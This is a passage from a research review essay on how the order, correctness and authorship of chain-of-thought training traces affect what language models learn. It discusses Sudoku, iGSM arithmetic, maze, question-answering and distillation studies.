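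The researchers then overrode the learned order at test time and filled the cell with the most confident prediction. Accuracy rose substantially without retraining. The network's digit predictions could therefore support a better order than the one it had learned, and its weak point was choosing which cell to fill, as in Shah and colleagues' solver-order network.

### Shuffling the steps of a logical argument

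Shuffling can also help if it preserves the dependencies between steps. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write step-by-step solutions to logic problems and list the earlier steps that each step used. They then created new versions by shuffling the steps while keeping each one after the steps it used. In the example above, a has to come first and b has to come before c, but d can go anywhere after a, so only 3 of the 24 possible orders of the four lines are allowed.

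One study fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 1,000 solutions from each of three collections of problems, with and without roughly 600 versions that had their steps reordered. Adding the reordered versions raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.0 points. Some of this gain may come from having more examples. The study's comparison of models after equal amounts of training covered shuffled premises in the problem statement, not shuffled steps.

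Comparing the solutions with reordered versions that ignored the dependencies between steps is a better test of whether those dependencies matter. Accuracy was lower with these reordered versions in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 7.64 points, on a collection called FOLIO with its premises shuffled, though the same model lost only 0.49 points with the premises in their original order. FOLIO's solutions were also the hardest to rearrange without breaking dependencies. In about half of them, fewer than a tenth of all possible orders respected the dependencies.

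This agrees with the Sudoku results, despite the paper's title. He and colleagues varied the order only where each step still followed from the text before it, much as Kniazev and Fijalkow's solver varied its choice among equally easy cells. When Li and colleagues shuffled whole steps of long mathematical traces, ignoring which steps depended on others, almost all the benefit of training disappeared.

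### Conclusions before derivations

Companies that show their models' reasoning risk having others train competing models on it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense based on the difference between reading an argument and generating one. It rewrites each trace so that intermediate conclusions come before the reasoning behind them, and removes self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Each of 31 participants compared two rewritten traces with their originals, and most judged the rewrites about as informative as the originals.

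Models learned less from the rewritten traces than from the originals. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.17 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training on the originals and 46.88 percent after training on the rewritten traces. Across six combinations of model and training data, average scores in mathematics, programming and science were 6.1 to 12.5 points lower with the rewritten traces.

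Ding and colleagues attribute part of the effect to order, since a model can do only limited computation before it writes the conclusion. But they moved the conclusions and removed the self-talk at the same time, so their experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Removing self-talk could matter by itself, because student models find those words hard to predict, and hard-to-predict words have a large influence on training. When Li and colleagues removed similar words from their traces, scores fell by at most 4 points. This suggests that the new order caused some of the larger drop Ding and colleagues saw, though the models and tests differed. Rewriting the traces with another language model may also have introduced errors. Training on the same traces with only the conclusions moved would isolate the effect of order.

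### Finding an answer in shuffled lines

A model can use a finished trace whose lines are in random order, even though order matters a lot in training. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* tested this with three models. Each model wrote its reasoning normally, and the experimenters then shuffled the lines and made it answer immediately. The table gives accuracy with the lines in their original order and after shuffling.

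| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (CodeElo) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

Shuffling lines lowered mathematics scores by less than half a percentage point, the loss stated in the paper's abstract, but programming scores fell by 2.5 to 9.6 points. A program's lines have to be in the right order, so a shuffled draft is probably harder to reuse.

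In mathematics, the models used the trace, because without one they solved between 0 and 4 percent of the problems. But they may have just copied the answer from it. To check this, the experimenters masked every occurrence of the correct answer in GPT-OSS-120B's traces. Accuracy fell to 73.3 percent with the lines in order and 71.3 percent with them shuffled, so order still made little difference.

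But masking the answer often leaves the model with very little to work out. One of the paper's example problems asks for the sum of certain number bases, which are 21 and 49. When every 70 is masked, the trace still has a line containing 21 + 49, and the model can do that addition wherever the line appears.

The experiment therefore tests a different task from the Sudoku studies. When a model generates a trace, each step has to follow from what it has written so far, but a finished trace already contains the intermediate results, and the model can attend to them in any position. A version of OLMo without instruction tuning did equally well on shuffled mathematics, which also suggests that finding an answer in a shuffled trace is a separate skill from producing the trace.

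### What the order reveals about the computation

Order effects are strong evidence about what a network can learn. In the Sudoku experiment, the network, the digits and the number of tokens were held constant, and the network could mostly do the task with solver order but could barely do it without. The natural explanation is that solver order breaks a long deduction into steps small enough to learn, and that the network then builds on the digits it has written.

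The results do not establish that a trained network works out the digits in the order it writes them. Solver order might instead help by giving the network easy examples during training. The network might learn a rule on cells that are ready to fill, then apply it several times within its layers and find a digit well before that cell's turn. Researchers could test for this by giving the network trained in solver order only the clues and asking for cells that the solver fills late. Shah and colleagues asked about arbitrary cells when they compared candidate sets, but they did not report how often the network's first choice was correct.

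The diffusion models predict every blank at each pass, so they may compute digits in a different order from the one in which they write them. The digit they write tenth, for example, may already have been their leading prediction at the first pass. Further training gave almost the same accuracy with the human-style and learned orders, so a high score does not show which sequence of deductions the model used.

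When a trace states its conclusion first, the derivation that follows cannot have produced that conclusion, because a transformer that writes from left to right cannot use text it has not yet written. At best, the derivation describes a computation that has already taken place in the activations.

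## Whether the trace must be correct for the problem at hand

A trace can list its steps in a sensible order and still contain errors or belong to a different problem. Small networks trained to solve mazes did at least as well with traces from the wrong maze as with correct ones. In September 2026, however, Puduppully and colleagues reported that in school arithmetic, training on traces from the wrong problem worked no better than training without traces, though partly scrambled traces still helped a great deal.

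### A word problem with a known graph

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye and colleagues built to imitate GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. Because a program creates each problem, there is a complete record of its quantities and how they depend on each other. This record is a graph with an arrow from one quantity to another whenever calculating the second requires the first.

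In an example from Puduppully and colleagues, every manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Every salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and every manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Every estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

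| Quantity | Depends on | Step in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| ilea per manatee | nothing | w = 18 |
| manatees per salt marsh | ilea per manatee | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| salivary glands per manatee | manatees per salt marsh | Q = A = 21 |
| organs per manatee | salivary glands and ilea per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| organs per salt marsh | manatees per salt marsh, organs per manatee | z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

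The answer is 14 and does not depend on the walruses. The problem doesn't mention the last two quantities, so the model has to infer them from a hierarchy in which habitats contain animals and animals contain organs.

The depth of a problem is the number of operations its answer requires. A quantity with *t* arrows leading to it counts as max(1, *t* − 1) operations, where a constant such as the 3 above also counts as an arrow. Copying a number is therefore one operation, and adding four quantities is three. The example has a depth of 5.

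The checker applies the four tests described earlier. In this problem, a trace would fail if it used m before defining it, if it gave 21 × 16 as 15, or if it stopped at the organs of a single manatee. It would also fail if it calculated m as A + w. A and Q are both 21, so the result would be the same, but the graph requires the step to read Q.

### Right answers after invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million new problems of up to 15 operations, all with correct traces. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several depths. Random guessing would score about 4 percent, but always answering 0 would score about 15 percent, because any product that includes a zero is zero. Scores near 15 percent are therefore little evidence that the model can solve the problems.

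The last two columns in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Valid traces that led to a correct answer | Invalid traces that led to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% (20 of 49) |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 31.6% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 96.0% | 33.3% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 93.9% | 33.5% |
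| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 31.8% |

The paper stresses the third column and concludes that correct answers and valid traces coincide less often as problems get deeper. In the last column, about a third of invalid traces led to a correct answer at every depth beyond the training range. The number of invalid traces, however, rose from 49 at 15 operations to 2,361 at 23. This suggests a simpler description: the network made more mistakes on deeper problems, but a mistake in the trace was about as likely to lead to a wrong answer at 23 operations as at 20.

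A score of one third is still about twice the score for always answering 0. The paper's breakdown of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations shows how many of them stayed correct despite the errors.

| What was wrong with the trace | Number |
|---|---|
| The checker could not parse it | 352 |
| It used a name wrongly, for example before defining it | 14 |
| It defined a quantity that is not in the problem | 6 |
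| A step read the wrong quantity, but the value was the same | 234 |
| A step read the wrong quantity, and a later step multiplied the error by zero | 119 |
| A step read the wrong quantity, and the final result was right anyway | 20 |
| A step read the wrong quantity, and no later step used the result | 4 |
| Other | 1 |

A reader could find the faults in the first two rows from the trace alone. The other 384 traces, about half of the total, look fine until someone compares them with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues point out that this matters for safety methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning, since a plausible trace may not fit the problem.

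These traces are weak evidence that the network reached its answers in some way other than following the steps it wrote. None of the 750 failed on arithmetic. In the 377 cases where a step used the wrong quantity, carrying out the steps as written still gives the right answer, so the network may have done that and been right by chance. This is common in iGSM because zeros are common, and problems with the answer 0 could make up about a quarter of all correct answers at this depth.

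The unparseable traces are harder to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, the network defined a lower-case u and later wrote a capital U. This looks like a notation slip, but other cases may be more serious.

The size of the effect also depends on the training run. The network gave both a valid trace and a correct answer on 39.7 percent of the 23-operation problems, but Ye and colleagues reported nearly twice that rate for the same training recipe. At the rate they reported, less than a quarter of the correct answers could have had invalid traces. A second run by Puduppully and colleagues scored ten points lower than their first at 23 operations. The share of correct answers with a valid trace varied less. It was 68 percent in both runs and 71 percent after twice as much training.

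### Swapped and scrambled traces

To test how much the content of the training traces matters, Puduppully and colleagues trained more networks on altered traces. Some networks learned from swapped traces, which came from unrelated problems. For others, the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the first 10, 30, 50, 75 or 100 percent of each trace's sentences into a single block and left any remaining sentences unchanged. The table gives answer accuracy.

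| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| none (answers only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| first 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| first 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| first 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| first 75% scrambled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
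| all scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The paper's abstract correctly reports that swapped traces "retain high in-distribution accuracy", but it omits that the network trained on answers alone scored about 6 points higher on average. Both averages are high because nearly half of the test problems need four operations or fewer, and both networks solved almost all of those. At eight operations, the answer-only network solved 84.6 percent and the swapped-trace network 66.4 percent. At 15 operations, neither scored much higher than always answering 0 would.

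In one sample output, for a problem about the bones of a shark, the swapped-trace network wrote three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, then gave the correct answer, 11. In another, for a problem about the animals in a "Newt Nook", it wrote almost the same three steps and again answered correctly. The problem doesn't help predict a swapped trace, so the most probable trace is likely to be much the same for every problem. Puduppully and colleagues also tried swapped traces with the same number of operations as the correct ones, and accuracy was no higher.

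Scrambling had very different effects. The network trained on traces with the first 10 percent of sentences scrambled did as well as the one trained on correct traces at every depth. The 2-point lead at 23 operations is well within the variation between runs. The network trained with 30 percent scrambled solved 74.9 percent of the 15-operation problems, about 50 points more than the answer-only network. Yet none of the traces from these networks passed the checker.

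That zero follows from the format, since any trace that opens with a scrambled block will fail. The block is unreadable, but it still contains the names and values from the original sentences. In one output from the network trained with 30 percent scrambling, two later steps used the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both values were correct. In another, the first readable step used 5 instead of 19, and the answer was wrong. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the network used the block as working memory.

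The small effect of light scrambling is less surprising given that a trace's first sentences have to state quantities that depend on nothing else, such as the 18 ilea, which the network can usually copy from the problem. Scrambling more of the trace affects quantities that take several operations to calculate. The network then has to produce their values in random order, often before it has written the values they depend on. Shah and colleagues' Sudoku networks had the same difficulty with cells in a bad order.

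The nominal percentages only roughly indicate how much text was scrambled, because scrambling always covers whole sentences. The 10 percent setting affected 21 percent of tokens, while the 75 percent setting affected only 61 percent. The two heaviest settings are also hard to compare with the others, because on problems beyond the training range those networks mostly failed to finish their outputs and so scored below a model that always answered 0.

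These results show fairly clearly that, on iGSM problems of more than a few operations, the trace has to contain information about the problem at hand. A network can still solve problems when part of that information is unreadable to people, but a well-formed trace about a different problem doesn't help.

### Padded traces and new questions

Ye and colleagues had argued that short solutions are a sign of planning. To test whether they only reflect short training traces, Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on padded traces, which calculate every quantity in the problem. The 15-operation problems had an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, and this network calculated 2.45 of them. The network trained on short traces calculated almost none. Networks therefore learn brevity from their training data.

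A third network learned from a mixture of 90 percent padded and 10 percent short traces. If it had reproduced that mixture, about 44 percent of its traces at 15 operations would have contained no unneeded quantities, counting traces for problems that have no such quantities. The actual share was 73.9 percent, perhaps because the network always wrote the most probable next token. Needed quantities get some probability from both kinds of training trace, while unneeded ones get it only from the padded kind. But to favor needed quantities in this way, the network must have had some way to distinguish them from unneeded ones, which is part of what Ye and colleagues claimed.

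The network trained only on padded traces was less accurate than the one trained on short traces at 15 operations (86.5 percent against 98.8 percent), but more accurate at 23 operations (68.7 percent against 58.0 percent). A second run of each gave 67.0 percent and 47.3 percent at 23 operations, so the advantage of padding on deep problems is probably real. Practice with the longer, padded traces may have prepared the network for deeper problems.

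The researchers also saw a problem with the questions. Every training problem asks about the end of a chain, a quantity on which nothing else depends, such as the number of organs per salt marsh in the manatee problem. A network that always calculated to the end of the chain would therefore appear to be selecting what the question requires. The standard problems also contain few unneeded quantities, and half of those with 20 operations contain none.

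Puduppully and colleagues separated these possibilities with two tests on the network trained on short traces. In one, they generated larger problems with more irrelevant sentences but still asked about the end of the chain. The network used almost none of the extra material, and only 1.3 percent of its correct solutions at 20 operations included an unneeded quantity.

In the other test, they kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. The share of correct solutions that included an unneeded quantity rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent on standard problems and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent on larger ones. Between 89 and 97 percent of the unneeded quantities in these solutions were steps toward the end of the original chain, compared with only 18 to 28 percent of all the unneeded quantities available. If the new question were about salivary glands, for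 example, the network would tend to go on to compute the organs but not the walruses.

The pattern of errors is good evidence that the network partly relies on finding the end of the chain. But the paper's claim that brevity "fails" in this test is too strong. More than 90 percent of the correct solutions to the new questions still contained nothing unneeded, even on the larger problems. A network that relied only on finding the end of the chain would presumably have included unneeded material in far more of them. The results show that brevity on the standard problems doesn't prove planning, but they are consistent with a network that usually selects what it needs and sometimes falls back on a habit from training.

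### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that a trace takes back

Swapped traces are wrong throughout, but training traces can also contain just a few errors. The damage then seems to depend on whether later steps build on those errors. Havrilla and Iyer (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data with Algorithmic Chains of Thought* by fine-tuning a pre-trained model of 410 million parameters on 20,000 traces of ordinary arithmetic procedures, such as adding numbers of up to ten digits column by column.

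Local errors were digits changed at random after a correct trace had been calculated. Errors that spread were digits changed during the calculation, so that later lines used the wrong values. The model learned addition perfectly even when every training trace had 70 percent of its digits changed afterwards. When errors spread, accuracy collapsed on every task once the error rate passed 50 percent. In the median-finding task, the model had trouble learning to divide by two at error rates above 30 percent.

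Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can attend to several good steps when one is bad, but has nothing reliable to attend to when all later steps are wrong. Their accuracy figures do not test this hypothesis directly. A simpler explanation for why the models tolerated local errors is that the right digit was still more common than any particular wrong one, as it was in Li and colleagues' traces with up to 70 percent random digits.

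The comparison has other weaknesses. A single error that spreads can corrupt many lines, so equal error rates can cause different amounts of damage. Such errors also made some traces much longer and led to wrong final answers, either of which could harm training.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, give more recent figures for errors that carry through to later steps. They inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated the steps that followed. After fine-tuning on these solutions, a one-billion-parameter model solved 13.80 percent of test problems within two attempts, compared with 43.61 percent after fine-tuning on correct ones. However, the lower figure is an average over several kinds of training data, two thirds of which had wrong final answers. Some paired a correct trace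 with a wrong answer, so the average doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong steps.

Errors in a trace can even help if they are cancelled immediately. In a follow-up study with iGSM, Ye and colleagues inserted false starts into correct solutions. In each false start, the trace begins to define a quantity that cannot be calculated yet, and then a special token cancels the attempt. In the manatee problem, a false start might name the organs per salt marsh before the organs per manatee have been calculated.

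When the training solutions had a 50 percent chance of a false start before each step, accuracy on problems with 23 operations rose from 78 to about 94 percent. Ye and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same, so this network saw fewer problems than the one trained on error-free solutions. Whether training rewarded the network for predicting the false starts or skipped over them made little difference.

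Even after such training, the network made few mistakes. When the chance of a false start in training was 20 percent, the network made fewer than 0.3 of them per problem. A correct continuation was still more likely at each step, so the network usually wrote one.

Training on false starts may help by giving networks practice at judging whether a quantity can be calculated yet, since trying too early was the most common mistake among networks trained without false starts. Ye and colleagues also gave a network trained on error-free solutions a detector for such mistakes and had the network rewrite any step the detector flagged. This raised accuracy only from 78 to 80 percent, so the chance to retry cannot explain most of the gain.

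Inconsistent training traces can also lower accuracy, even when nothing in them is false. Havrilla and Iyer deleted lines at random from every addition trace. Accuracy fell to about 60 percent when they deleted three quarters of the lines, but was 91 percent when they deleted all of them. They suggest that partial deletion gives the model too many different forms of trace to learn from. Valmeekam and colleagues saw a similar dip when they trained on mixtures of correct and swapped maze traces.

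### Why swapped traces helped in mazes

Compared with training on answers alone, training on swapped traces slightly lowered accuracy in iGSM but raised it from 10.0 to 83.3 percent on Wilson mazes in Valmeekam and colleagues' small networks. The difference between mazes and arithmetic does not fully explain this, because swapped traces also slightly lowered accuracy when the same group fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mazes. The small maze networks are the exception, and the main puzzle is why they did so badly when trained on answers alone.

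Puduppully and colleagues suggest that deeper iGSM problems need more sequential steps and unfamiliar mazes do not. The claim about iGSM has good support. The swapped-trace network solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, 82 percent at seven and 30 percent at eleven, as one would expect if it had to do all the work within its layers. Nobody has measured how many sequential steps a network needs to solve one of these mazes. Even if the number is small, that would explain only why a network can solve mazes without a relevant trace, not why the answer-only network, which had the same layers and the same mazes, failed on 90 percent of them.

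The spread of errors does not explain the difference either. In both tasks, a swapped trace contains no correct steps for the problem at hand that the network could use to recover.

A better candidate explanation is extra computation. An A* trace for one of these mazes can be thousands of tokens long, and a network might use those positions to work on the actual maze in parallel while it writes a trace for another one. Extra positions would help little in iGSM, where the operations have to be done in sequence. This explanation fits both results, but no one has tested it on mazes. A direct test would be to train a network on the same mazes with a row of dots in place of each trace, though a negative result would be hard to interpret because Pfau and colleagues' networks often failed to learn to use dots.

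Swapped traces might also act as regularization, meaning a change to training that discourages a network from memorizing its examples. Going by the number and size of the training batches, the small maze networks were trained on each of their 500,000 mazes about four times. A network trained on answers alone could have memorized some of the paths, and writing an unrelated search first might have made that harder. The iGSM networks were trained on a new problem every time, so regularization would not have helped them. This explanation is also untested. If it is right, the answer-only maze network should do much better on its training mazes than on new ones, and training it on fresh mazes should remove most of the gap.

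Finally, even an A* trace from another maze contains general information about grids, such as which coordinates are next to each other and how distances add up. A network that starts from random weights has to learn all this, and a short path gives it far fewer examples than a long search does. Qwen3-8B had probably already learned enough about coordinates, which would explain why swapped traces did not help it. The answer-only iGSM network had about 25 times as many training examples as the maze networks, which may have made up for its lack of traces.

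Retraining a network to answer directly, as Nye and colleagues did after training with scratchpads, could test this last explanation. If a maze network trained on swapped traces then gave the path directly and still solved most mazes, the benefit would come from what it had learned about grids. If its accuracy fell back towards 10 percent, that would mean the network needs the extra tokens when it solves a maze, even though they describe a different maze.

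## Whether it matters who or what wrote the trace

Language models usually learn more from reasoning that another model wrote than from reasoning that people wrote. But traces from different authors also differ in length, wording and correctness. When researchers control for some of these differences, the author seems to matter much less. Nearly all of this work measures answer accuracy, and nobody appears to have tested whether models trained on human-written reasoning carry out the steps they write.

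### What varies with the author

For the earlier three-line problem, a solver would write "a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14". A person might write "b is 7, so c is 14". A reasoning model might write "Okay, I need b first. That's 3 + 4 = 7. Wait, is b 4 more than a? Yes. So c is 14." If a student (the model in training) learned best from the reasoning model's version, the cause could be the extra length, the vocabulary or the check in the middle.

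The correctness of the steps also depends on who or what wrote them. A solver's steps are correct by construction, and people who write solutions for published collections usually check them. Researchers often filter model-written traces only by their final answer, which keeps traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Traces also differ in how close they are to what the student would write itself. The usual measure is perplexity. If the student gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, given the problem and the tokens before it, the perplexity of the trace is

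exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>)

A perplexity of 4 means that the student's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Familiar wording lowers perplexity, but so do repetition and padding, so perplexity also partly reflects a trace's length and vocabulary.

### Human-written and model-written solutions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human solutions with those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as training data, using five collections of problems in mathematics, programming and common sense. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 examples at a time. When they tested each model on the kind of problem it had trained on, GPT-4's solutions led to higher accuracy than the human ones in all ten comparisons, though sometimes by very little. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on two of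 the collections.

| Training solutions | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition algebra (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 41.3% | 18.5% |
| human | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4's detailed rewrites of the human solutions | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4, told to work step by step | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4, without that instruction | 59.7% | 30.2% |
| Mistral's own answers, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% |

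The human solutions barely improved the student. In algebra they averaged 162 tokens, against 327 for GPT-4's. But length cannot explain the gap in results, because the detailed rewrites averaged 484 tokens and still did much worse than GPT-4's ordinary answers.

The last row is the best evidence for closeness. GPT-4 changed Mistral's answers only where it found mistakes, so most of the wording was Mistral's own. Across the five collections, these solutions were shorter than GPT-4's, and some contained errors that GPT-4 had failed to fix, but they worked about as well as GPT-4's own solutions.

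Ren and colleagues also tested closeness by comparing low-perplexity and high-perplexity versions of the same answers. Mistral scored 30.3 percent in algebra with the low-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers and 23.1 percent with the high-perplexity versions. In the parallel test with Claude, all six scores for the low-perplexity set are identical to those for Claude's original answers, so that set was probably the originals. If so, the test compared originals with paraphrases, and paraphrasing may have introduced mistakes that also affected the scores.

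*Shape of Thought* used paraphrasing in the opposite direction, to bring human solutions closer to what the student model would write. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was instructed to reword human solutions to competition problems, keeping them correct and adding no detail. Accuracy rose from 17 to 20 percent for a 2-billion-parameter student and from 30 to 37 percent for a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger student reached only 34 percent when trained on the 27-billion-parameter model's own correct solutions.

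The reworded solutions kept the human ideas, so at least part of the disadvantage of human-written solutions comes from their wording. But rewording lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, so perplexity seems not to capture most of what made the new wording easier to learn from. The paper reports the best score from each training run, which makes small differences less trustworthy.

Another of its experiments varied correctness while keeping closeness nearly constant. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and the experimenters mixed these with its solutions that had correct answers. The table shows the smaller student's accuracy. The starting loss is the average −log *p* per token early in training, so a lower value means the text was closer to what the student would write.

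| Training solutions | Accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| human | 17% | 0.86 |
| model, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| model, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| model, 25% deliberately flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| model, 50% deliberately flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| model, 75% deliberately flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| model, all deliberately flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Closeness therefore cannot make up for thoroughly bad reasoning. Ordinary solutions with wrong answers did much better than the deliberately flawed ones, probably because most of their steps were sound. The researchers read ten of these ordinary solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with correct answers. This makes sorting traces by final answer a poor way to compare correct with incorrect reasoning.

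These solutions are all fairly short. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compares long ones, using the same 50 competition problems whether a human or a model wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-32B scored 19.3 percent on 256 competition problems after training on traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. After training on human-written reasoning, it scored between 3.9 and 5.5 percent, no better than when it was only shown 20 worked examples in its prompt. The human traces averaged 2,700 to 3,200 tokens and QwQ's about 3,400, so length explains little of the difference.

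The people who wrote the traces were former mathematics competitors, and they tried four versions to close the gap. In the first, they wrote out their thinking in detail. In the second, they added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, and in the third they worked through simple special cases. The team had also noticed that people write up a solution after finding it and often put conclusions before the supporting steps, so the fourth version addressed that habit. None of the revisions helped. As in Li and colleagues' keyword experiments, words like "wait" did not seem to be what made a trace useful to the student.

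This comparison controls for the problems, the student and, roughly, length, but not for how close the trace's writer is to the student. QwQ and the student belong to the same family of models, and the team chose each QwQ trace from 512 attempts. When an ordinary Qwen model edited the fourth human version, accuracy rose from 4.5 percent to 7.8 or 10.0 percent, depending on the editing instructions, which again suggests that wording matters. The student also saw each of the 50 examples 50 times, so quirks in a few texts could have had a large effect.

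Students may also learn more from traces written by models similar to themselves. In *Hint Tuning*, students learned more from their own traces than from those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept one model's answers but replaced its reasoning with text in the style of the student's model family. This raised two coding scores by 4 and 7 points, but only in single training runs where scores could swing by 30 points between checkpoints.

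These comparisons between human-written and model-written traces score only final answers, so they don't show whether human-written traces teach a model to follow its steps. People's habit of stating conclusions first is a reason to doubt that they do, because it puts the steps in the same unhelpful order as the rewritten traces of Ding and colleagues. Researchers could test this by having people write solutions to iGSM problems, which come with a full dependency graph of their quantities.

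### Rule-generated traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, varied whether the trace was correct while keeping its form almost the same. In one example, the question is where a man worked while he was also at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The context lists ten facts about him, and the answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The correct trace, written by a simple program, first names the relation between the two periods ("during") and then quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace follows the same template with a wrong relation and a wrong fact, but the correct answer still comes after it.

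They used three collections of questions. CoTemp QA has questions about overlapping dates like the one above, MARCO has real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI has simple synthetic stories. The table gives answer accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Questions and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
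| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, and training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five. The student evidently didn't need a trace for most of these questions, which is unsurprising when the answer is in the context and takes only a step or two to find.

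The incorrect traces also didn't always teach the students to write incorrect steps. On MARCO, Qwen quoted the right passage 52.5 percent of the time after training on wrong passages and only 40.6 percent after training on right ones. Llama showed the same reversal. Either the "wrong" training passages were not reliably wrong or the scoring was too lenient. On bAbI, students trained on incorrect traces never quoted the right facts, so bAbI is the cleanest test. Training on incorrect traces there lowered Llama's score by 8 points and didn't lower Qwen's.

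Bhambri and colleagues' headline finding is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of test problems. This average hides a very wide range. Their error rates imply that a correct trace led to a correct answer about 95 percent of the time on bAbI, 48 to 57 percent on CoTemp QA, and only 5 to 7 percent on MARCO. (These are calculated by treating the reported rates as shares of the correct traces, because as shares of all problems the MARCO rates would contradict the accuracy figures.)

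A correct CoTemp QA trace quotes the sentence that contains the answer, so a student that used its trace would only need to copy from it. The failures on CoTemp QA therefore suggest that students don't use their traces, but scoring may explain some of them. Some questions have two correct answers, and accuracy seems to count a partly correct response as wrong. Qwen scored 52.9 percent on accuracy but 70.6 on F1, which gives partial credit. On MARCO, the type of question may matter, since a model may easily find the passage for a question that needs a description, yet word its answer differently from the reference.

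A statistical test in the paper found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and the paper concludes that the two are independent. But failing to find a link doesn't prove that there is none. The test also covered only students trained on correct answers paired with incorrect traces, whose steps were irrelevant, so it says little about students trained on correct traces.

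### The most useful traces were the hardest to read

For CoTemp QA, Bhambri and colleagues also collected DeepSeek-R1 traces that led to correct answers, and had GPT-4o-mini summarize and explain them. They fine-tuned four students with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each type. The original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The correct rule-generated traces gave the lowest.

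This comparison controls for very little. An R1 trace often runs to a few hundred words, while a rule-generated one is a sentence or two. More importantly, the R1 traces include work that the rule-generated ones leave out. In one example, R1 checks the dates of each of a woman's jobs against the period in question. The rule-generated trace starts with the relation between the periods, so the student has to compare all the dates in its activations before it writes anything useful. That could explain why rule-generated traces helped less than R1's, and sometimes less than no traces at all, regardless of who or what wrote them.

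In a separate study, 100 people rated the four types of trace, 25 for each type. Each participant saw five questions, each with an answer and a trace. The table gives some of the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct rule-generated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how well it explained the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
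| how easy each step was to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| how well it agreed with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| how mentally demanding the task was | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

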